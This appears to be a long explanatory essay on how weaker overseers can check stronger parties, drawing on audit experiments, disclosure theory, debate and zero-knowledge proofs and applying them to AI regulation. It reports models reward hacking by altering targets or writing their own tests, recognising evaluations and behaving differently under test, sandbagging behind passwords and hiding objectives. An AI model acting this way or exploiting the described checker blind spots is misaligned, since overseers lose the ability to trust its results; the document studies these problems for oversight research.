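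The drawback is noise, since no individual cheat gets the correct penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this can do in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They trained a small model on number puzzles, which it had learned to "solve" by changing the target number. Randomly checking 28% of the answers that passed, and weighting the corrections in this way, reduced cheating to below 1%. However, the model then solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than a model trained with the same number of better-chosen checks. Checking every passing answer gave results within about two points of the better-chosen checks. The random corrections were therefore right on average, and the harm came from the noise and from which answers happened to be checked.

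### What more sampling cannot fix

An overseer who knows less has a lower d, the chance of recognising a violation when looking at one. Checking more cases raises p but not d. If the programmer reviewing the payments program can't recognise its security flaw, checking more such programs won't help him find flaws like it.

Sampling can help indirectly, by giving reviewers more time for each case. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a hidden flaw in a minute, and a 1 in 2 chance in an hour. Reviewing all 90,000 changes for a minute each would catch one flaw in 1,000. Spending the same total time on a random 1,500 changes, at an hour each, would catch about one in 120. But if a flaw is beyond the reviewer's ability, the chance of spotting it stays near zero however long the review takes.

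The chance of catching at least one of several violations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of violations and q is the chance of catching any particular one. At a sampling rate of 1%, auditors who recognise everything they sample have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 violations, but only a 1% chance of catching a single one. If they recognise half of what they sample, q falls to 0.5% and the chance of catching one of the 300 falls to 78%.

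Even that figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each violation gives the auditors a new, independent chance to detect wrongdoing. Suppose that they can recognise only half of all kinds of violation. If a company commits only one kind, their chance of catching it cannot exceed 50%, however many violations it commits. Training makes this worse by strengthening whatever behaviour escapes correction. Li, Wang and colleagues assumed a reliable checker in their experiments, and warn that one with blind spots would push the model towards behaviour the checker misses.

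Still, by this formula, a small sample should include a bad habit that a model learned in training, because the habit will probably appear in thousands of conversations, across every copy of the model.

### Audits of roads, workplaces and factories

The best evidence that audits deter comes from rural Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages, each about to build a road as part of a project that typically received about $8,800. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of these projects. Before building began, Olken told a random selection of villages that auditors would certainly examine theirs. After the roads were finished, engineers dug holes in them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the villages had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared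 that with what the village claimed to have spent.

About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages that did not expect to be audited for certain, compared with 19% in villages that did. The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points across several estimation methods. The reduction was similar in villages that the auditors visited only after the road was finished, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough.

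But raising p from 4% to 100% reduced the missing money by only about 30%. Olken attributes this to d and F. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a supplier's bid that wasn't in writing. Villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing, but the auditors could rarely prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. The more likely penalties were public embarrassment and defeat at the next election. In audited villages where the head faced an election within two years, Olken estimated the missing share at only about 6%.

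An AI regulator could easily end up in the auditors' position. A developer's records might show that it cut a test short or failed to document a decision, but not that the model was dangerous or that anyone had hidden a result. For deterrence, d has to be the chance of proving a violation well enough to punish it.

The Indonesian audits may also have shifted some corruption from theft to nepotism. In audited villages, relatives of the head of the road project were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on it. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken leans towards seeing the hiring of relatives as a substitute for theft, though he acknowledges that relatives may have been more reliable workers.

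Olken also tested something closer to a fire alarm. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations sent out to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, and less of the wage money went missing. Losses on materials, which made up most of a road's cost, did not fall, so the overall effect was small. He suspects that people came to protect their own wages and had less of a personal stake in the materials.

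There is also evidence that random inspections improve safety at the workplaces inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied 409 workplaces in California that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% compared with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. The estimated fall in injuries has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2.1% to 17.7%. A US Department of Labor review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate because the researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves.

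A larger study used a lottery in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) selected workplaces for inspection from 13,251 dangerous ones. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, being selected reduced serious injuries by only 3%, which was not quite statistically significant. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later used the same programme to estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The estimates probably differ partly because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited about a quarter of the others. The 3% figure is safer to rely on because the researchers committed to their method before seeing the result.

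None of this shows whether the fear of an inspection made other workplaces safer. Levine (2012) told Congress that the Californian study's method could not measure this. He also said the researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller injury logs, so a firm's own records can make an inspection look harmful. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it judged its audits by how many incidents developers reported.

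### Choosing where to look

Random inspections of industrial plants did poorly in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 plants. According to the research network J-PAL, 481 of these received extra inspections, which more than doubled the total. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When its staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of the others less than once. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by staff reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

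OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same three researchers. OSHA tends to inspect workplaces with bad records. Johnson and colleagues found that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using an algorithm to pick the workplaces where an inspection would do the most good.

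Li, Wang and colleagues found an even larger difference in model training. Their second experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems by supplying its own tests, which the grader then ran. At the start, the model cheated in about a quarter of its attempts. The researchers could carefully check only a third of the answers that passed, and they heavily penalized every cheat they caught.

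| Which passing answers they checked | Attempts that cheated by the end of training |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| All passing answers to randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All passing answers to the problems with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |

The successful method also used about half as many checks as the random ones, because there were fewer passing answers to check once the cheating stopped. It worked because training scores each answer against the model's other attempts at the same problem. A cheat that passes where most attempts fail gets the biggest reward, so catching it does the most good.

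The penalty mattered as much as which answers were checked. When the researchers only reduced a caught cheat's score to that of an ordinary failure, targeted checks left cheating at 46%, because the cheats they missed still earned full marks. A regulator that only confiscates the profit from the violations it catches has the same problem. Coverage mattered too, as targeted checks on 20% of passing answers stopped the cheating but checks on 10% did not. These were small models in short training runs, so the exact rates will probably differ elsewhere.

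But a weak overseer may not know where to look. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Indian regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. The stronger party may also learn what attracts attention and avoid it. An overseer should therefore spend some of its budget on a random sample, to find problems it doesn't suspect. Johnson and colleagues could work out where inspections did the most good only because OSHA had chosen some inspections by lottery.

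There are too few frontier developers for a regulator to pick companies at random, but it could sample within each one. For example, it might draw 200 records from a developer's safety tests, or from the work of the AI agents the developer uses internally. The regulator would need a complete list of records and would have to make the draw itself after the work was done, so that the developer could not in effect choose the sample.

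### When an opponent chooses what the judge reads

Debate is the most targeted form of checking, because an opponent who knows as much as the speaker tells the judge where to look. In February, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* how few bits (single 0s or 1s) the judge might then have to read.

Suppose the answer to a question depends on a calculation of about a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one by a simple rule such as "both must be 1". Alice writes out the result of every step. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob gives the number of one. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits, then reads the two inputs and the result of that step. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, Alice loses. The judge has read 23 bits in all. In general, a calculation with s steps needs at most

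log₂(s) + 3

bits, so doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit to what the judge has to read. With the same 23 bits, a judge who picked steps at random could check seven of them, and would find a single error about once in 150,000 attempts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to every question that a debate can settle efficiently, including the PSPACE problems covered by the original debate theorem. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also show that the judge can't do much better, since an answer that depends on all n bits requires reading at least about log₂(n) of them, and choosing some of them at random lowers that minimum by at most three bits.

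The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob can always find the faulty step. Real debaters can't always find it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. The judge must also know the rule for each step and apply it without error. That is easy when the rule combines two bits, but much harder when the step is a claim that a safety test was realistic enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the cases still to study include debaters with limited computing power, judges that are themselves opaque language models, and questions of human value. They have not tested whether debates between real models need as little reading as the proof suggests.

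The judge's light workload also depends on Alice writing out a million steps and Bob being able to check all of them. Few critics of an AI developer have the files or the staff to check that much.

### Cars and models that recognise a test

Sampling fails badly when the party being checked behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US law allowed.

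Every model had to pass the official test before going on sale, so p was about as high as it could be. But d was close to zero, so repeating the test a thousand times would have produced only clean results. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, but the risk of a penalty that size hadn't deterred the people responsible, presumably because they didn't expect any test to find the software.

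Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They could do this without understanding the software or knowing that it existed, because they measured the cars in conditions that it did not treat as a test. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted to the software the following year. In 2017, the EU began to require road tests for new types of car, in addition to laboratory tests.

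Language models can show a similar pattern without anyone programming it. They can sometimes tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Staged tests often contain clues, such as an invented company, oddly tidy files and a convenient opportunity to do something wrong. Since at least 2025, leading models have done much better than chance at telling records of tests from records of ordinary use. Some models also write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. When researchers weakened the internal signals associated with that recognition, some models misbehaved more often, which suggests that their good results had depended partly on recognizing the test.

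A model may detect a test without mentioning it, so an overseer can't solve the problem by discarding the tests in which the model's output mentions being tested. More realistic tests help, but the overseer then has to be better at imitating real use than the model is at detecting an imitation. As models improve, a weak overseer probably won't be able to do this.

Sampling from real work avoids the contest. If a developer keeps complete records and picks some at random afterwards, the model can't work out from a task whether anyone will review it. The developer can then compare how the model behaves in real work and in staged tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in none of 3,000 staged tests but in 12 of 3,000 randomly chosen real tasks. That difference is too large to be luck, and the developer should stop relying on those tests for that rule.

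A regulator that has to decide before a model is released has no public use to sample. It could request records of the developer's internal use, which often begins earlier, though employees may ask the model for different things than the public will. Even then, a model might behave well in ordinary work and badly only in a rare situation that the sample does not include.

### Disasters that happen once

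Random sampling also protects poorly against a single catastrophic act. If an overseer checks n randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tasks with no failures, the rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, which might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attacks on a power grid.

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched puts the chance of a disaster at less than one in ten million a year. To support that figure by observation alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of disaster-free use, totaled across all the places where the model runs, under constant conditions. The developer in their sketch therefore argues instead that the model lacks the ability to cause a disaster.

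Random checking also does little for a safety argument that one false claim can overturn, which is why the debate protocol of Li and colleagues penalises such arguments. If a safety case depends on twelve safeguards and one of them doesn't work, checking three at random has only a 25% chance of including the faulty one.

Deterrence is also weaker when the harm is disastrous or irreversible. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a worse disaster doesn't bring a larger penalty. A developer also can't correct a model's score after the model has done something irreversible.

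For the few kinds of action that could do such harm, an overseer has to check every case before it takes effect. A developer might require a person's approval whenever an agent tries to copy a model's weights out of the company or switch off a monitoring system. Sampling the routine work would free reviewers' time for this. An approach called AI control similarly reserves a limited number of trusted reviews for the outputs that look most suspicious. Both methods depend on recognising dangerous actions, which a more capable model may be able to disguise as routine.

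Sampling is more useful against disasters that take a long time to prepare. If an agent needed 300 separate forbidden steps to prepare an attack, reviewers checking a random 1% of its work would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, though they would still have to realise what the step was for.

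## Which claims can the weaker party check for itself?

A verifiable claim comes with evidence that the weaker party can check without trusting the speaker. For example, finding the two factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer. When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, an overseer can know far less than the stronger party and still catch every wrong answer. Few claims about AI are as easy to check as a multiplication, but some come close.

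### Proofs, tests and logs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had made the proof with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that no human-readable paper came with it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

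Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
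4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Only the first check required an understanding of number theory, and it covered a short statement rather than 17 million lines. Someone who could never have found or followed the proof can therefore be as sure of the result as an expert. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand by Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

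An overseer of AI is most likely to go wrong at the first check, by asking for a proof of the wrong theorem. A model might correctly prove that a payments program never transfers more than the balance of an account, even though an attacker can still read the customers' passwords.

Running code against tests is a weaker check because the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of. It is weaker still if the model can write the tests, as the model that learned to cheat on programming problems did.

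A random check can be almost as good as a proof if the problem has the right structure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of Freivalds' check, which tests whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices) correctly. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the textbook way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then the first, and compares the result with the claimed product times the same column. This takes about three million multiplications. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After twenty such checks, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing.

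People make mistakes even in simple checks, though, and the same paper calculates the effect. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. Someone who carries out 98% of checks correctly would accept a true claim only 67% of the time if it had to pass twenty checks. With five checks, that rises to 90%, but a false claim then has up to a 4% chance of passing.

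These calculations only work if we know the chance that a check will expose a false claim, however cleverly the other side responds. We know it for Freivalds' check, but not for the follow-up questions an official asks a developer about its safety tests. Her questions may be useful, but she can't calculate how confident ten satisfactory answers should make her.

Signed logs solve the narrower problem of detecting edits to old records. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Each night, a developer could compute a fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the day's records and the previous night's fingerprint, then sign it and send it to the regulator. Changing one word of an old record would change that night's fingerprint and every later one. When the regulator draws 200 records at random months later, she can tell whether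 anyone has edited them since, but not whether they were true when the developer wrote them or whether it left some out.

### When silence should count as bad news

A developer may withhold evidence that would be easy to check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out what a buyer should conclude from such silence. In one example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number, even if he has no competitors.

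Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman and suggests that a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator is in a similar position. An official who knows about a developer's test can therefore treat silence about the result as a sign of failure.

Silence is harder to interpret if the official isn't sure that the developer has a result. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and didn't explore the case where the buyer can't. Suppose that only half of developers have run a certain safety test, that their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the others would have scored the same on average. If a developer can't prove that it never ran the test, silence could mean either a bad score or no score. The official should then treat silence as a score of about 41, so every developer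 that scored below 41 gains by hiding its result. If the law requires every developer to run the test, silence can only mean a bad score, so hiding one no longer helps.

The official also has limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found that the seller shows him the most favourable ones. If a developer has 40 test results and the official can study only five, the developer will show her the best five. If the lowest of those is 62, she can infer only that the other 35 are no higher. She would learn more by picking five at random herself.

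The argument also covers only facts that are easy to explain and check, which is a problem when the weaker party lacks expertise. Grossman points out that a doctor can easily tell a patient where he trained and how many malpractice suits he faces, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand his contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check that. Much of what a developer knows about its model's safety is similarly hard for a non-expert to understand or check.

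Grossman turned to warranties for qualities that are too hard to verify. A buyer can't judge how well a factory built a car, but he notices when it breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, a rational buyer suspects that the car is bad. A developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model does. An official might learn something from this promise about common, visible harms, such as leaks of customer data, but she would learn little about the risk of a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

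Real people also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a simple game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. First players disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Those who expected higher guesses when they said nothing withheld more, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

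An official who reviews a few major models a year, and may never find out what a developer held back, gets very little of that feedback. She would do better to count every missing result as a failure than to judge why it is missing. Disclosure laws go further by removing the developer's choice to withhold results, if someone can enforce them.

### What a developer can prove about itself

In 2020, Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues applied the idea of verifiable claims to AI companies in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Many companies had published ethical principles too vague for outsiders to hold them to. Brundage and colleagues wanted claims specific enough for evidence to count against them, and suggested ten ways to produce it, including outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, detailed records of how a company built a system, and secure chips. Some of the technical ideas were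 far from practical for large models, but researchers have since made progress on several.

A developer can now prove that a particular model gave a particular answer. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which doesn't reveal them but prevents the developer from substituting others later. It then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites proofs of this kind for image-recognition networks and large language models, and others that cover a model's training. An official could use one to confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. However, the proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

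Secure hardware is much faster. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a report of what software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered the software. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical defences. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer running its own data centre has.

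The same hardware can show that a test was run as described. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware. The prototype didn't require the model's owner to reveal the weights or the auditor to reveal the questions. The hardware signed a record of which model took which test and how it scored.

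Even a genuine record can mislead if the developer chooses which one to show. A model with a 10% chance of passing a test has an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts. The developer could run the test twenty times and submit only the signed record of a pass. To prevent this, the regulator could require the developer to register each run before it starts, so that the regulator would notice any missing result.

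### Training a model to write checkable answers

Models that train only to get the right answer can end up writing solutions that people find harder to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to correct this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. Their method had three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
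2. A larger model, the prover, trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. The verifier trained again on the new solutions, including those that had fooled it, and the cycle repeated.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people with limited time to check, even though training used only a small model as the checker. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers.

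The sneaky role acts somewhat like an opponent in debate, since it finds the verifier's weaknesses before the helpful prover can exploit them. But the method needs known answers to train the verifier and to decide which role to reward. It could help a developer whose model must explain its answers to new problems similar to those it trained on, but it is less promising for problems where nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

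One later approach fixes the verifier in advance. *Human-LLM Deliberation* describes the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), which must prove each answer to a hand-written program. Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the largest number that divides two others. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The verifier can check that 21 divides both, but it must also check that no larger number does. The model therefore supplies the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The verifier rejects every wrong answer, however persuasive the model becomes, because it checks only arithmetic. Training affects only how often the model proves its right answers.

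Results are less clear when the checker is another language model with no such guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation* reports simulations in which one model questioned another about very hard exam questions. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. But when the researchers told the other model to defend wrong answers, the checker rejected most of them.

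A regulator can refuse any safety case that its staff can't follow, which gives the company a reason to write more clearly. It could also pay specialists to write safety cases with hidden flaws, then use those cases to train and test its reviewers.

### Checking a claim about a secret

Developers often object that outsiders can't check their claims without learning trade secrets. Cryptographers have a partial answer in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that one of two balls is red and the other green. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Her answers convince him that the colours differ,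 but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Proofs of this kind exist for any claim that a program can check quickly from the secret data. Chiesa and colleagues asked whether they also exist for claims that depend partly on something outside the program, such as an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. In one of their examples, an employer needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. An AI system has drafted the assessment from medical records that the worker wants to keep private, and checking the assessment requires a physician's judgement. In another, a company wants to convince a business partner that a new drug has certain properties without revealing the molecule.

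They proved that this is impossible in general. In a simplified version of the drug example, each row of a huge table stands for a possible molecule and each column for a laboratory test. The results are random, and anyone can look one up, but only by naming the molecule. The company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were a procedure that let an honest company convince its partner without revealing the molecule.
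2. A cheating company could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed every test, and follow the honest company's procedure using the invented results.
3. The partner would receive the same messages as from an honest company whose molecule really had passed. The only difference would be in that molecule's row of the table.
4. To avoid being fooled, the partner would have to look at that row. With 40 tests, the table has about a trillion rows, so the partner could hardly find the right one by luck.
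5. The procedure must therefore lead the partner to the molecule's name, which is the secret it was supposed to protect.

Neither a longer check nor a debate helps. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the business partner.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way round the problem by having the laboratory sign each result together with the name of the molecule it tested. Handing over the signed results would prove the company's claim but reveal the molecule, so the company instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds validly signed results showing a pass on every test. Such a proof is possible because a program can check the signatures without contacting the laboratory. The partner can check the proof quickly, without repeating any experiments.

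The method requires people to trust the laboratory, whereas debate relies on an honest opponent. The laboratory sees every molecule, and it must sign only genuine results and keep its key safe.

The result from Chiesa and colleagues seems to bear on AI regulation, though they do not discuss it. A developer could prove its model's score on a multiple-choice test without revealing the weights or the questions, because the score is an ordinary calculation. But whether a model's answers would help someone build a biological weapon is a matter of judgement. Suppose a biologist grades 400 answers, and the developer claims she found fewer than four of them dangerous. The developer has good reasons besides commercial ones to keep the answers secret. If the biologist signs each grade, the developer can prove the claim to an official, or to several governments, without showing any of them the answers.

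The signature would prove that the biologist gave the grade, but not that the grade was right. Forensic experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them, and a biologist paid by the developer might do the same. The developer might also ask five biologists and use the grades of the most lenient. The official should therefore choose the biologist and require her to number every grade she signs, so that the developer can't leave any out.

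An agency that can demand the files needs signed grades less. The EU's AI Office could read the 400 answers and hire its own biologist. Signed grades would be more useful to Britain's AI Security Institute, which can't demand the files and can only ask for them, and to governments that a developer does not trust with its secrets. They would also make trade secrets a weaker excuse for refusing to support a claim with evidence.

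### From a passed test to a safe system

With all these tools, an official could be sure that a developer had tested the right model, reported every run and passed, but she still wouldn't know that the model was safe. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a list of good practices or a collection of evidence because a safety case must contain an argument for an outcome. In a safety case, a developer that has followed its own safety framework, its company-wide policy for managing risks, must also explain why a model that meets the framework is safe enough.

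The argument for a model's inability to help with biological weapons might run like this:

| Step | How far can an official check it herself? |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the danger threshold on every run | Fully, with signed records |
| No better tester could have got a higher score | Partly, by hiring other testers |
| A model below the threshold gives attackers no serious help | Hardly at all, as it depends on expert judgement |
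| Users will not be able to make the model much more capable | Not yet, as it is a forecast |

If she is certain of the first step and 90% confident of each of the other three, and the doubts are independent, she should be only 73% confident that the whole argument holds. That is far too low to demonstrate the one-in-ten-million risk that the developer wants to show. Making the first step more secure would not narrow that gap and could distract her from it.

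A regulator could avoid these judgements by setting a specific rule, such as a maximum score on a named test. Buhl and colleagues say such rules are easier to enforce consistently and for outsiders to scrutinise. But officials would have to know which tests matter, and the rules could quickly become outdated. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't push companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case makes the developer responsible for choosing the tests and defending that choice, which makes sense when the developer knows more. The developer must also overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe, so gaps in its argument should count against it.

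The disadvantage of a safety case is that an official has to judge the argument and may accept a weak one. Buhl and colleagues also worry that regulators who never have to write detailed rules may develop less expertise and depend more on the industry. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most people who use them think they do.

Officials can still make some of the uncertain steps easier to monitor. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model goes beyond those limits, the developer must write a new case. An official may be unable to judge the forecast behind the limits, but she can check the date, and she could check the amount of further training in a signed training log.

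## Can an outside auditor find what the stronger party hides?

An official who can't check a developer's claims herself can rely on an outside auditor with more time and expertise. But the auditor may find a problem and keep quiet, or look hard and miss it. The best evidence about auditors who keep quiet comes from Indian factories, and the best evidence about auditors who miss things comes from experiments in which researchers hid something in an AI model and asked other people to find it.

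### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, a plant could buy a report for as little as $200, although an honest audit of a typical plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably never took the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

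Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. They picked about half of these at random and changed four things:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool of money, and was about $900 whatever the report said.
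- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth.

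The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, even with some repeat readings. And assigning auditors by lottery achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the package might therefore get much less than an 80% reduction.

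Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the engineers could check their readings with the same equipment. The auditors mainly lacked a reason to be honest. An AI auditor might be honest and well paid but still not know what to look for.

### Searching a model for something hidden

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something, and another team tries to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score answers in training. Four teams investigated without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky,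 but it suggests that auditors need more access than a customer has.

Later that year, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at Britain's AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is. The "red team" trained five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the question included a secret password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

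The "blue team" had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal states. It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagging model but missing the other and accusing all three honest ones. Calling every model honest would have been right for three of the five.

In the next phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance, which exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, making them look as if they had been hiding something, and the team still got only two out of five right.

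For many purposes, an auditor doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging. To find out whether it can help with a cyberattack, she can train it on a correct example and then test it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training to developers for now. An outsider would need the developer's permission to retrain the model, and a correct example may not exist for tasks that no human can do. The method may also work less well on a model that learned to sandbag by itself than on one with a password. The game involved only one blue team and tests with clear right answers, so we can't infer from it how often auditors would fail in general.

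An auditor with better tools may still fail to find what a model hides. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with tools the researchers give it. Some tools produced accurate guesses about the hidden behaviour, but the agent didn't always use those tools effectively.

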